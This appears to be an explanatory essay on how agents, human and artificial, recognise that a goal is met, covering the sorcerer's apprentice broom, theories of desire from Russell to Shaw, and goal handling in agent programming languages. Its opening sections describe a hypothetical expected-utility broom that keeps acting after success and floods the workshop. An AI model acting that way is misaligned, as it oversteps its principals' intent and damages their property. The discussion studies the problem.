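# How an agent can tell that its goal is met, and how terminal goals are specified

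## Goals, tests and stopping rules

An agent is a person, animal, robot, flight-booking program or anything else that acts to bring about some state of affairs, which is its goal. A goal can be met without the agent noticing. The agent can also be wrong about whether the goal is met, or correctly believe that it is and carry on anyway. The philosophy of desire and decision theory, the theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, each deal with part of this problem. In artificial intelligence the problem is practical, because a designer has to decide what, if anything, a machine should check before it stops.

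The stock illustration is Goethe's 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling*, in which a sorcerer leaves the house and his apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath. The broom keeps fetching water after the tub is full, and the apprentice shouts at it to stop. Only a magic word will turn it back, and he has forgotten it. He splits the broom with a hatchet, but both halves get up and fetch water. The master then comes home and sends the brooms into the corner. Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice, and writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) took the story from the film, with a cauldron as the vessel.

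They also changed how the broom works. Nate Soares, speaking as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the safety of advanced AI, asked an audience at Google to imagine that Mickey writes the broom a computer program. The transcript, Soares's *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, went up on a forum for effective altruists, the "EA" of the title. The program contains a scoring function, which the slides of Soares's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* set out in two lines:

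U = 1 if the cauldron is full
U = 0 if the cauldron is empty

The broom calculates the expected score of the actions open to it, then takes one that scores high. It may not have time to examine every action, so it need not find the best one. This broom floods the workshop too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose talk Soares was adapting, concedes in MIRI's *AI Alignment* that arguing from a cartoon is arguing from fictional evidence. A flood in a film is no reason to expect one anywhere else, so the broom is useful only as an illustration.

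But the two brooms flood the house for different reasons, and a missing criterion explains only the flood in Goethe's poem. Goethe's broom, as far as we know from the poem, has no way to tell that the tub is full. The apprentice can tell, but he can stop the broom only with a word he has forgotten. Soares's broom has its goal written into its program and estimates how likely the cauldron is to be full, but it keeps pouring anyway.

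### Three questions about one cauldron

The cauldron filling up, the broom judging that it is full, and the broom stopping are three separate events. They are easy to mistake for one because, when all goes well, each causes the next. A small breakdown can let one happen without the others.

Suppose the broom watches the water through a camera, and steam fogs the lens. When the water reaches the brim, the goal is met even though the broom can't tell. Philosophers who hold that a good life consists in getting what one wants usually treat desires in the same way. In *Desire-Fulfilment theory*, Heathwood (2015) gives the standard view that a desire is fulfilled if the desired state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person knows about it or feels anything.

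Now suppose the lens is clear but the cauldron has a crack. The broom sees water at the brim, judges the cauldron full and stops, and then the water drains out, leaving the cauldron empty. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, mentions two more ways the broom can go wrong: its cameras may malfunction, or its memory may hold a false record of what they showed.

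An agent can also recognise that its goal is met and keep going. Soares's broom can be 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, which counts as recognising it by any ordinary standard, and still fetch another pail because that might raise the probability slightly. A simpler broom could do the same without using probabilities, if its program recorded "full" in a log that no other part of the program read.

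A broom can also stop for reasons unrelated to whether the cauldron is full. The hatchet might work this time, the river might run dry, or the clock might strike one after Mickey had told the broom to work only until then. An observer who sees only that the broom has stopped therefore can't tell whether the cauldron is full.

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and it is fairly easy to design a broom that fits each one. When the answers do go together, it is because a sensor's reading changes with the water level and a rule makes the broom's stopping depend on that reading. Either the sensor or the rule can fail while the other still works.

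### The vocabulary

*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, by Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, gives an exact definition of an agent that is useful because it keeps the agent separate from its task. The agent consists of a controller and a body, and the body is a list of the things in the world that the controller can read and a list of the things it can set. A goal state is a state the agent should reach, and a failure state is one it should avoid. The agent has performed a task successfully once the history of the world contains a path that reaches every goal state and no failure state. This definition does not require the agent to know that it has succeeded.

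Their worked example shows how much this omission matters. A car starts at position 2 and has to get past position 10 in under five seconds with some energy left. Its controller can read only the position and set only the power, so it can't directly read the time or the energy, which the other two parts of the goal depend on. It might work them out or be told them, but the task succeeds or fails whether or not the controller knows them.

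Five terms describe what lies between a goal and the moment when an agent stops. The 90 per cent figure comes from Arbital, where the broom gets its full score once the cauldron is at least that full. The float is not part of Arbital's example and is added here.

| Term | Meaning | For the cauldron |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction condition | What must be true for the goal to be met, whether or not anyone checks | Water fills at least 90 per cent of the cauldron |
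| Satisfaction criterion | A standard, inside the system or outside it, for judging whether the goal is met | The float stands at or above the 90 mark |
| Explicit criterion | A criterion that exists as a separate, readable item, such as a formula, a number or a checklist | A line in the program with "90" in it, which a reader could find and change |
| Satisfaction test | The procedure that applies the criterion and returns a verdict or a degree | Reading the float and comparing it with the mark |
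| Stopping rule | The condition on which the system in fact ceases to act for the goal | The test comes out positive; or the clock strikes one; or someone speaks the magic word |

A float valve's satisfaction condition is that the water has reached a set level. Its criterion is the position of the float, which can give the wrong reading if the float sticks. The stopping rule is whatever actually makes the agent stop, even if the designer specified something else. The broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" has a stopping rule that works, the magic word, but it is unrelated to how full the tub is.

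Everyday descriptions of goals seldom specify exactly what would satisfy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Nora, who desires tea. That description doesn't settle whether her desire is satisfied if she has a cup but doesn't drink it, or if she drinks one in ten years. She probably wants to drink one soon, but even then she might protest that she didn't get what she wanted if the tea is stale or contains arsenic. Similarly, the instruction "Fill the cauldron" doesn't specify how full the cauldron must be, by when, or for how long.

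Goals differ in how long their result must last. An achievement goal is to bring something about once, and a maintenance goal is to keep something true. If Mickey wants the cauldron filled, the broom may leave when it is full. If he wants it kept full, the broom should stay and top it up as water evaporates. It can rest while the cauldron is full, but the goal remains in force. Thórisson and colleagues regard the difference as one of degree. They argue that any physical goal state has to last for some time, at least long enough for something to detect it, so an achievement goal is a maintenance goal with a short term. That is sensible advice for scoring a robot, but as a definition it would make meeting the goal depend on the detector, when a cauldron that was full for a microsecond was still full even if no instrument could have detected it.

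The other distinction concerns why an agent has a goal. An agent pursues a terminal goal, or final goal, for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because reaching it helps with another goal. Philosophers of desire distinguish intrinsic from instrumental desires in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one desire can be both. For example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Goethe's apprentice wants the water for a bath, so getting it is an instrumental goal. The full cauldron is a terminal goal for Soares's broom, since nothing else appears in its scoring function, and getting to the river is instrumental.

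An agent can stop pursuing an instrumental goal once the goal it serves has been met. For example, an agent that understands that the water is for a bath can stop adding water when the bath is ready. A terminal goal serves no further goal, so any point at which the agent has done enough has to come from the goal itself, from the way the agent chooses its actions, or from somebody outside.

### Expected utility

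Soares's broom chooses by expected utility, and much of the argument about whether agents can stop depends on how that works. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, in most modern versions by how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. In symbols:

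EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it behind is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so the expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The theory recommends taking the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 5.

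The sizes of the utilities matter, as well as their order. If they are changed to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for a dry walk without it, the walker still ranks the three outcomes as before. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should now leave it at home. Whoever specifies a machine's utilities therefore determines which risks it will take, as well as how it ranks outcomes.

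An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is a maximiser. The broom's utility function is also bounded, meaning that it has a highest possible value. The utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so the expected utility equals the probability of a full cauldron. For example, if the broom is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron will be full, the expected utility is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0, or 0.999.

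The formula has no term for being finished. It ranks acts, including doing nothing, and the agent will do nothing only if that ranks highest. The function "1 if full" does not imply that the agent should fill the cauldron and then rest, though people tend to read it that way. Yudkowsky warns against this reading in the MIRI talk, pointing out that the agent can always make a full cauldron slightly more probable.

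### The question in its two readings

Does a system with a terminal goal need a criterion for recognising that the goal is met? Put like that, the question runs two together. One is whether there must be a satisfaction criterion at all: some standard, in the system or outside it, for judging whether the goal is met. The other is whether the criterion must be explicit, a formula or number or checklist that someone could point to. A yes to the second carries a yes to the first, but the first can be true and the second false, if a system does apply a standard and the standard is spread through its workings with no separate item to read off. (A thermostat is the familiar borderline case.)

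Training makes the second reading a real possibility. Thórisson and colleagues note that an agent can receive a task as a description in advance, with hints, or only as a reward each time it reaches certain states. If an agent trained only by reward ends up with a standard for success, nobody wrote that standard, and it may not include an explicit "90".

Whether an agent needs a criterion for its goal being met depends on what the criterion is for. The broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" pursues its task of fetching water, apparently without any criterion. A broom ordered to make twenty trips and halt would stop on time without checking the water level. A criterion seems most necessary for judging that the goal is met, but it is unclear what may count as a criterion for that judgment.

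Whether an agent that wants the cauldron full must know when it is full depends on what wanting is, and philosophers disagree about that. On the most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. This definition includes beliefs about which actions lead to a full cauldron, but no stored standard, no check, and nothing about what happens to the disposition once the cauldron is full. On a rival theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Wanting then does include some capacity to register success, although the seeming can be false and need not be readable. So the fact that the agent wants the cauldron full settles the first reading only for someone who has already chosen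 a theory of desire, and it doesn't settle the second on either theory.

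## What satisfies a desire: its content coming true, or the striving coming to an end

Any theory of wanting has to explain what makes a desire be for one thing rather than another. Philosophers have given two classic answers. One is that a desire has a content, such as "Annie eats a ham sandwich", and is for whatever makes that content true. The other is that a desire is a kind of restlessness, and is for whatever ends the restlessness.

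Getting what one wants usually also ends the striving, so the difference is easy to miss. But in an example from Baumann's *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Annie might eat the ham sandwich she wanted and still be hungry, or eat a cheese sandwich instead and be more pleased than the ham would have made her. The paper is about Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who gave the opposing answers. As before, this report uses "satisfaction condition" for what must be true for the goal to be met, which Baumann calls a "fulfilment condition". He uses "satisfaction condition" for what ends the striving.

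### Russell's behaviour-cycle

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell set out to replace what he took to be the common-sense view of desire. He thought it radically mistaken, though he conceded that logic could not refute it. On that view, "I hope it will rain" and "I expect it will rain" express two attitudes to the same content, an image of rain. Also on this view, desire causes the discomfort of wanting and the actions that follow.

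According to Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, Russell had two motives for his theory. He wanted to explain human behaviour in terms fairly similar to those that fit animals, and psychoanalysis had persuaded him that people are poor judges of their own desires. For example, Russell describes people who have an impulse to hurt someone they hate, and who therefore come to believe that he is wicked and that punishment will reform him. They say they want to reform him, but their actions serve the impulse to hurt him.

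Russell models desire on hunger. An animal short of food feels discomfort, which makes it move about in ways likely to turn up food. It keeps moving until it eats, then becomes quiet. Russell calls such a series of movements a behaviour-cycle. The movements tend to cause a certain result and continue until that result comes about, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts them. The cycle's purpose is the result that ends it, normally in a period of rest that he calls quiescence. The animal desires that purpose while the cycle lasts. The definition does not require the animal to picture the food in advance, and Russell describes the primitive part of desire as "a push, not a pull".

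People also have beliefs about what will bring them rest, and these beliefs are often false. Russell calls a desire conscious if a true belief of this kind accompanies it, and unconscious otherwise. On this theory, a man who is sure he wants promotion, gets it and is as restless as before has found out that he wanted something else. He could not have known sooner, because "only experience can show what will have this sedative effect" (Russell, quoted in Baumann). Russell adds that believing one wants a thing tends to cause a real desire for it, so the man may also have come to want promotion.

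Russell defines what satisfies a desire as whatever makes the agent stop. On this definition, if the cycle of behavior ends without interruption, the agent has got what it wanted, and it needs no criterion for judging that it did.

This is a generous definition of desire. Water stays in restless motion until it reaches the sea or a place it can leave only by going uphill, and Russell admits that one might therefore say that rivers desire the sea. He thinks people don't say so because physics accounts for the water, and that they might stop ascribing desires to animals too if they knew more about them. (Baumann raises the similar problem of the thermostat.)

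### The punch

Wittgenstein's objection takes up one sentence of his *Philosophical Remarks*. Spelled out, it runs:

1. What a person desires is whatever brings to an end the behaviour that the desire started.
2. Someone wants to eat an apple. A punch in the stomach takes away the appetite, and the person stops looking for an apple.
3. So the punch is what the person wanted from the start.
4. But the person wanted an apple and did not want a punch.
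5. So the first premise is false.

Wittgenstein doesn't say whom he is criticizing, though Griffin thinks there is little doubt that he meant Russell. Wittgenstein's sentence contains only the second and third steps, and he leaves the reader to notice that the conclusion is absurd.

Russell might have anticipated this objection, since he had used almost the same argument against William James in *Theory of Knowledge*, written in 1913. James held that an idea of a dog counts as knowledge if it leads to experiences that end with a real, barking dog. Russell imagined setting off for the next street to find his dog and falling into a coal-cellar into which the dog had also fallen. He would have found the dog, but he hadn't known where it was. Griffin turns the case against Russell by supposing that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so by Russell's later theory the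 fall is what he wanted.

Russell's definition could exclude the punch as an accident, but to apply that exclusion, an observer has to tell an interrupted cycle from a completed one without already knowing what the agent wanted. Russell defines an accident as purely physical laws intervening to cause mechanical movements. Griffin's counterexample is a bottle that slips from a man's fingers and smashes. It falls in the same way whether or not he meant to let go, so his behaviour alone can't show whether he failed to get a drink or succeeded in dropping a bottle. The start of a new cycle is even harder to detect. If someone goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and eats an apple, an onlooker sees what looks like a single apple-getting cycle.

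Russell also says that the movements *tend* to cause their result, and looking for apples does not tend to end in a punch. Griffin finds this defence circular, because we must identify searches for apples before we can know how they tend to end. The defence also counts persistent failure as success. By this test, a police force that rarely catches anyone would want criminals to escape. People have searched for the elixir of life but never found it, so no statistics about how their searches ended could show that they were looking for it.

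Baumann thinks Russell can do better by appealing to pleasure. A punch ends the wish for an apple, but it brings no pleasure or relief. Russell can say that a desire reaches its purpose only when it ends pleasantly and the agent's own behaviour, set off by the discomfort, produced that ending. The second requirement rules out cases like a stranger slipping a happiness drug into someone's coffee.

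That deals with the punch, but not with another example. Wittgenstein points out in the *Blue Book* that people sometimes say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me". As Russell uses the word "wish", this makes no sense, because if the pear brought contentment then the pear was what the person wished for. The pear is a harder case for Russell than the punch because the wish ends pleasantly, through the person's own action and without any accident, and the person still hasn't got what he wished for.

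Wittgenstein himself holds that the identity of a wish determines what would fulfil it. We can know that getting an apple would fulfil the wish for an apple without eating one, just as we can know what would make "it is raining" true without waiting for rain. He writes that a wish "seems already to know what will or would satisfy it", even when the thing is not there. Whether an apple will take away the discomfort is a separate question that only experience can answer. He also told students at Cambridge that because a wish may never come true, what someone wishes for now can't depend on future experience.

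### Adding reinforcement

Baumann finds this convincing, but he notes that Wittgenstein offers no alternative account of his own. So it remains unclear how a state of mind comes to be about apples in the first place. Jamie Whyte tried to explain this in the early 1990s while keeping part of Russell's theory. His approach, success semantics, explains what beliefs and desires are about by the conditions under which the actions they cause succeed. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs the basic definition roughly as follows. G is the satisfaction condition of a desire D if and only if:

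- there is an action A such that D causes A, A causes G, and G makes D go away; and
- D's going away makes D more likely to cause A in future.

Getting chocolate from the fridge ends a desire for chocolate and makes another trip to the fridge likelier next time. A glass of sour milk can also end hunger, but nobody is keener to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry, so on this account it doesn't satisfy the hunger. A punch that takes away someone's appetite doesn't satisfy it either, for the same reason.

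The pear passes, however, if the person goes back to the same bowl next time. Whyte saw a similar problem with someone who wants real cherries but can't tell them from imitations. She eats the imitations, stops wanting cherries and becomes more likely to buy from the same seller. He also saw the opposite problem, where a friend slips cherries into her handbag. Her desire to possess some has come true, but she doesn't know it, so the desire may not go away and nothing is likely to reinforce what she did.

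Under Whyte's amendment, a basic desire is for whatever would still quench it, and still reinforce the action, however much the agent's perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that this is circular, since what counts as an improvement depends on what the agent wants. It seems to matter that the woman might learn to tell real cherries from fake ones, but not that she might learn to see subatomic particles. It is hard to explain why without mentioning that she wants cherries.

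Some desires can come true only after the person is dead, so they can't get their content from reinforcement. Chandler mentions the desire to be cremated and the desire for one's distant descendants to prosper. Whyte proposed to explain the content of such desires by starting from the basic desires. On this account, a belief's truth condition is whatever would be enough for the action it helps to cause to fulfil any desire it combines with. A non-basic desire is then a desire for whatever the actions it helps to cause are guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs behind them are true.

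Chandler argues that the theory can't begin to work outwards from one desire to others. Suppose the theory has settled what a woman's craving for chocolate is for, and she has a belief that sends her to the fridge whenever the craving comes. If that belief never combines with any other desire, it can't help to settle what any other desire is for. Suppose instead that it also combines with her desire for her descendants to have good teeth, and leads her to throw the chocolate away. Then the theory can't yet determine when the belief is true, because that depends on every desire the belief combines with, and the desire about teeth still has no content.

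This means the scheme cannot fix contents one at a time. A defender could try to fix them all together, by looking for an assignment of contents that fits the basic desires and both principles, but would then have to show that only one assignment fits. Chandler also doubts the principle for non-basic desires, because if an agent's beliefs are true, its action is often guaranteed to bring about far more than the agent cares about, as when opening the fridge also lets the cold out.

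### Desires that lapse

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued in 2008 that some desires are neither satisfied nor frustrated. This conflicts with the standard view in philosophy, that a desire is satisfied if its content is true and frustrated otherwise. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, reconstructs their argument with the case of Tom, who wants to eat and then loses the desire. If he eats anyway, so as not to offend his host, it seems wrong to say that his earlier desire has been satisfied. If he goes to bed without eating, it seems equally wrong to say that it has been frustrated.

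McDaniel and Bradley call Tom's desire cancelled. On their theory, a desire relates a person to two propositions, its object and its condition, and is cancelled if the condition is false. For ordinary desires, the condition is trivially true. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their article, mentions the desire to have an ice cream later if one still feels like it, and a child's desire for Santa to have a nice Christmas.

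Liz Harman has suggested that many desires that look conditional are unconditional ones that people haven't thought through. For example, a child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up may have taken for granted that he would still want it as an adult. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), from the same blog, defends the conditional reading by arguing that it explains why a grown man who no longer wants to be a fireman is no worse off for not being one.

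Shaw thinks that the puzzle about Tom depends on confusing three things that "Tom's desire is satisfied" can mean:

- the proposition that Tom eats is true;
- Tom's desire, a state of his mind, has a true content;
- Tom's desire has ended in the normal way.

The third meaning is close to Russell's, except for the word "normal". A man who swallows a desire-erasing pill no longer wants to eat, but the pill doesn't seem to have satisfied his desire. A desire to eat ends normally when eating ends it, through the mechanisms that make people feel full. "Normal" here refers to the biological function of those mechanisms, not to how often they work. An insatiable desire is the opposite case, because Tom can be eating while nothing ends his desire to eat.

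| What happens | Tom eats | His desire has ended | It ended normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| He eats until he is full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He takes the pill and doesn't eat | No | Yes | No |
| He eats, but his desire is insatiable | Yes | No | No |
| He loses the desire, then eats to please his host | Yes | Yes | No |
| He loses the desire and goes to bed | No | Yes | No |

Shaw finds it plausible that when a desire ends normally, its content has also come true. That works for a general desire to eat, but less well for a desire for an apple, because eating a pear might end that desire through the same bodily mechanisms without making its content true.

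The distinctions do explain the case of the host. Tom's desire is satisfied in the sense that he eats, but not in the sense that eating brought the desire to its normal end, because the desire had already gone. Their explanation of the bedtime case is less convincing. If "frustrated" just means "not satisfied", Shaw has to accept that Tom's desire was frustrated, which seemed wrong to begin with. If it means something stronger, such as that Tom feels thwarted, Shaw replies that the standard view can use "unsatisfied" instead. But it is still odd to count an unsatisfied desire against a man who has gone to bed not wanting to eat. Shaw's distinctions also don't help with Santa, since the child's desire hasn't lapsed. Shaw claims only that cases like Tom's don't require us to accept McDaniel and Bradley's theory, and allows that its success with other puzzles might still support it.

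A desire may still matter after the person no longer has it. Shaw compares two kinds of desire that the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed, passing desires and desires about what happens after one's death. Someone who wanted to swim by moonlight but no longer finds it appealing has no reason to swim. But if Alice wanted a David Bowie song at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it, even though she no longer wants anything.

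### Baumann's reconciliation

Baumann sides with Wittgenstein on what a desire is for, but he thinks Russell had a point about how people know their own desires. He asks what is wrong with saying "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" Both halves could be true, since an apple may or may not bring contentment. The remark is also not odd if the speaker means that she could eat much more than an apple or would rather have a steak. But if she means that the apple won't satisfy her in any way, it sounds paradoxical.

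According to Baumann, desire and satisfaction are only contingently related, but a rational person who believes that she wants something also believes that getting it would be satisfying to some degree. A reluctant drug addict may believe that he wants the drug and also that, all things considered, taking it will be more dissatisfying than satisfying. Baumann considers him irrational both for holding these beliefs together and for wanting the drug. Experience also has a role, as Russell thought, because people learn which things satisfy them and come to want those things for that reason.

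This works best for desires like hunger. Someone who wants to be cremated can't expect to enjoy it or to feel relief afterwards. Baumann does at one point describe a wish's fulfilment as satisfying "or choice-worthy in any way", and a person can think cremation choice-worthy. But believing that has nothing to do with the striving coming to an end, so the reconciliation then keeps little of Russell's theory.

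### Whether a desire needs a criterion

None of these theories requires an agent to have an explicit criterion in order to have a desire. Baumann comes closest, because his rational person believes in advance that an apple would satisfy her, and could presumably say so. But that belief is about what getting the apple would be like, so it doesn't help her check whether she has got one. It also applies only to people who have beliefs about their own desires, and infants and animals may have no such beliefs.

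Wittgenstein argues that a wish fixes in advance what would fulfil it. This gives the wish a satisfaction condition, but it doesn't follow that the agent has a criterion for telling whether that condition is met. For example, someone can want her distant descendants to prosper, and there is a fact about whether they do, but she will be dead by then and can't apply any test. Baumann notes that Wittgenstein's view doesn't seem to imply anything in particular about how people know what they want, and he leaves open whether a person must represent all of a desire's content.

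On Russell's theory, a person needs a criterion to know what he wanted, but not to have the desire or to stop striving. To find out what he wanted, he has to notice when he becomes calm. This sign is the same for every desire, and he can't use it to discover that he settled for the wrong thing, because on this theory whatever calmed him was the right thing.

Whyte's basic desires and Shaw's normal endings both depend on something in the agent that responds to success. Hunger, for example, has to fade when a person eats, but she doesn't have to think about whether she has had enough. One could call this an implicit criterion, though a rather crude one if it can't distinguish a pear from an apple or a real cherry from an imitation.

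If McDaniel and Bradley are right, the desire's condition also matters. Tom doesn't have to check whether he still wants to eat, because his motive for acting on the desire disappears when the desire does. But a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas may go on leaving out mince pies for years, even though the condition has failed from the start.

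## Whether the criterion must be represented inside the system

An agent may be able to want something without having a criterion for success, and yet need one in order to stop once it has succeeded. The argument for this is short:

1. To stop because its goal is met, a system must respond differently when the goal is met and when it isn't.
2. Responding differently takes a comparison between how things are and how they should be.
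3. A comparison takes a stored standard.
4. So a system that stops because its goal is met must contain a stored standard.

Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues come close to this conclusion for software in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*. They object to platforms that treated a goal as an event that triggers a plan, or simply as a procedure to run, because a program built this way has no description of the state it is supposed to bring about. It therefore can't check whether it has succeeded or whether success has become impossible.

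The opening premise is hard to deny, since it covers only systems that stop because their goal is met. A broom that stops after twenty trips doesn't respond to the water level, but it isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't stop because the cauldron is full. The premise should say, however, that a system responds to a sign that the goal is met, such as the position of a float, and will stop even when that sign is wrong.

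The step from responding to comparing is weaker. When a water bottle is turned upside down in a dog's bowl, water runs out until it covers the mouth of the bottle, and then no air can get in and the flow stops. When the dog has drunk enough to uncover the mouth, the flow starts again. The bottle responds differently to a full bowl and a half-empty one, but nothing in it seems to make a comparison. Someone could say that the height of the mouth is the standard and that the water touching it is the comparison. That saves the premise, but it also means that Russell's rivers and a ball that rolls to the bottom of a basin have standards.

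A comparison also doesn't always need a stored standard. A robot can find a lamp by turning until its left and right light sensors give equal readings, without storing a target brightness. A decorator matching paint compares the wall with a colour card that somebody else supplied. So the argument shows that a system has to be sensitive to some sign of success, but whether that sensitivity amounts to a stored standard depends on the system.

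### Goals written down as descriptions

The criterion is represented most explicitly in a planner, a program that searches through sequences of actions in a model of the world until it finds one that ends in a goal state. At each step it applies a goal test, which checks whether the state it has reached in the model is a goal state. For the broom, the test might be a line of code that returns true for any state in which the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full.

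A planner applies its goal test to predicted states, so passing the test only ends the search for a plan. A broom that carries out its plan without checking the cauldron will stop pouring when the plan runs out, whether or not the cauldron is full.

Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a hungry cat that knows there is food on a table and plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. Once the cat is on the chair, somebody moves the chair away from the table. The cat makes a new plan to go by way of a shelf, finds food on the shelf, eats it there and abandons the rest of the plan. If the person had moved the food instead, the cat would have completed its original plan and found the table bare. A cat that treated finishing its plan as success would walk past the food on the shelf in the first case and stop at the bare table, still hungry, in the second.

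Their remedy is a construct written Goal(s, P, f), where s is the condition for success, P is a set of plans and f is the condition for giving up. If s or f already holds, the program does nothing. Otherwise it runs a suitable plan from P and stops as soon as s or f becomes true. If the plan finishes and neither is true, the program tries again. For the cat, s holds when there is food at its location, and f holds when there is no food anywhere.

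This is much like the test-operate-test-exit loop that the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). Their example was hammering a nail. A person tests whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes it if it sticks up, and tests again, stopping when it is flush. The loop has no other exit, so it makes no provision for giving up if the nail bends. The condition f adds a second exit. Winikoff and colleagues also have the program check for success while a plan is running, whereas the hammerer tests between rounds of hammering.

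In the programming language GOAL, which de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, introduced, the description of the goal is itself the criterion. A GOAL agent keeps one database of beliefs and another of goals, with sentences from the same logical language in both. No sentence may be among the goals if the beliefs already imply it. After each action the program updates the beliefs and then the goals:

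new goals = old goals, minus every goal that the new beliefs imply

Under what De Boer and colleagues call blind commitment, an agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved it. Their example is a shopping agent with the goal of having bought two books from an online shop. Once it believes it has bought one, it deletes the goal of having bought that book but keeps the goal of having bought both. Each of its rules for action applies only while it has the goal of buying a book, so no rule applies after the second purchase.

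Even then the program doesn't halt, because De Boer and colleagues define every run of a GOAL agent as infinite. The shopping agent takes idle steps forever. If one of its rules had depended only on beliefs, such as "if you are at the bookshop, search for a book", the agent could have kept searching after it had no goals left. A programmer can also use an action called "drop" to delete a goal that the agent doesn't believe it has achieved, so the "if and only if" holds only by default.

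The shopping agent's belief that it has bought a book may also be wrong. In the formal definition, an action updates the agent's beliefs, and the new beliefs depend only on the action and the old beliefs, so the shop's reply can't affect them. If the programmer specified that paying leads to the belief "bought", the agent will have that belief even if the bank has declined the card.

### Commitment strategies

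A blindly committed agent cannot give up a goal that is impossible. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) sets out to make explicit when an agent can drop its goals. It defines a persistent goal as one that the agent believes is not yet met, and that it keeps until it believes either that the goal is met or that it never will be. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that Cohen and Levesque do not analyse the "other reasons" for which an agent might drop such a goal. For example, Goethe's apprentice might decide he no longer wants a bath.

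*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) distinguishes three degrees of commitment. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. The broom example in the right-hand column is not from the paper.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | What ends the broom's trips, apart from believing the cauldron full |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Nothing |
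| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success possible | Believing that the river has dried up for good |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Ceasing to have a full cauldron as a goal |

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, but they don't prove that it will actually succeed. One of their axioms rules out putting things off indefinitely, so every intention must end at some time. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes that it has succeeded, so it must eventually form that belief.

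Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that whatever the agent believes is true, so if the agent believes the cauldron is full, it is full. They admit that real agents would find this axiom hard to satisfy. They also point out that the proof does not use their axiom connecting intentions with actions. A broom could therefore satisfy the theorem by doing nothing and coming to believe that the cauldron was full.

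### The thermostat and the blue-minimising robot

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room warms, the strip bends, and at a certain temperature it breaks the circuit that powers the heater. Turning the dial changes the temperature at which this happens. The number on the dial is an explicit criterion, since anyone can read and change it. However, the strip would bend the same way if somebody scratched the numbers off.

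Many electric kettles use a similar strip without a dial. Steam from the boiling water heats the strip, which snaps into a different shape and switches the kettle off. The kettle stops because the water is boiling, and it does so fairly reliably. Its criterion lies in the metals and the shape of the strip, and no part of it says "boiling". The two devices work in much the same way, so what makes the thermostat's criterion explicit is mostly that people have a means of reading it. (They differ in another respect. The kettle has finished when the water boils, whereas the thermostat has a maintenance goal, and only the heater gets to rest.)

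A system can also store a number explicitly without using it as a criterion for success. Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps its camera around, fires whenever the blue component of the image passes a stored threshold, and then continues. An observer would say that it is trying to rid the world of blue objects.

Alexander puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot shoots at the hologram rather than the projector, to no effect, and does the same each time it comes back. With a lens over its camera that makes yellow look blue, it shoots at yellow things. Adding a separate module with human-level intelligence and teaching that module how holograms work doesn't change the robot's behavior, because it still runs the same program. Alexander calls it "a behavior-executor,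 not a utility-maximizer", and any goal of destroying blue things belonged to the people who built it.

The robot compares every image with a stored threshold, which determines when it shoots, but it has no criterion for having succeeded. No camera reading counts as being finished, and in a room with nothing blue in it the robot would keep moving and sweeping. So finding a stored number and a comparison inside a machine isn't enough to show that it has a criterion for success, because one also has to know what the machine does with the result.

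### Behaviour or internal structure

In the comments on Alexander's essay, Wei Dai imagined a second robot that behaves the same way as Alexander's but chooses its actions by their consequences. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and gives lower utility to worlds with blue cells. So it contains a description of the outcome it is after, which Alexander's robot lacks. Since the two robots behave the same way, either both have a goal or neither does, unless having a goal depends on internal structure.

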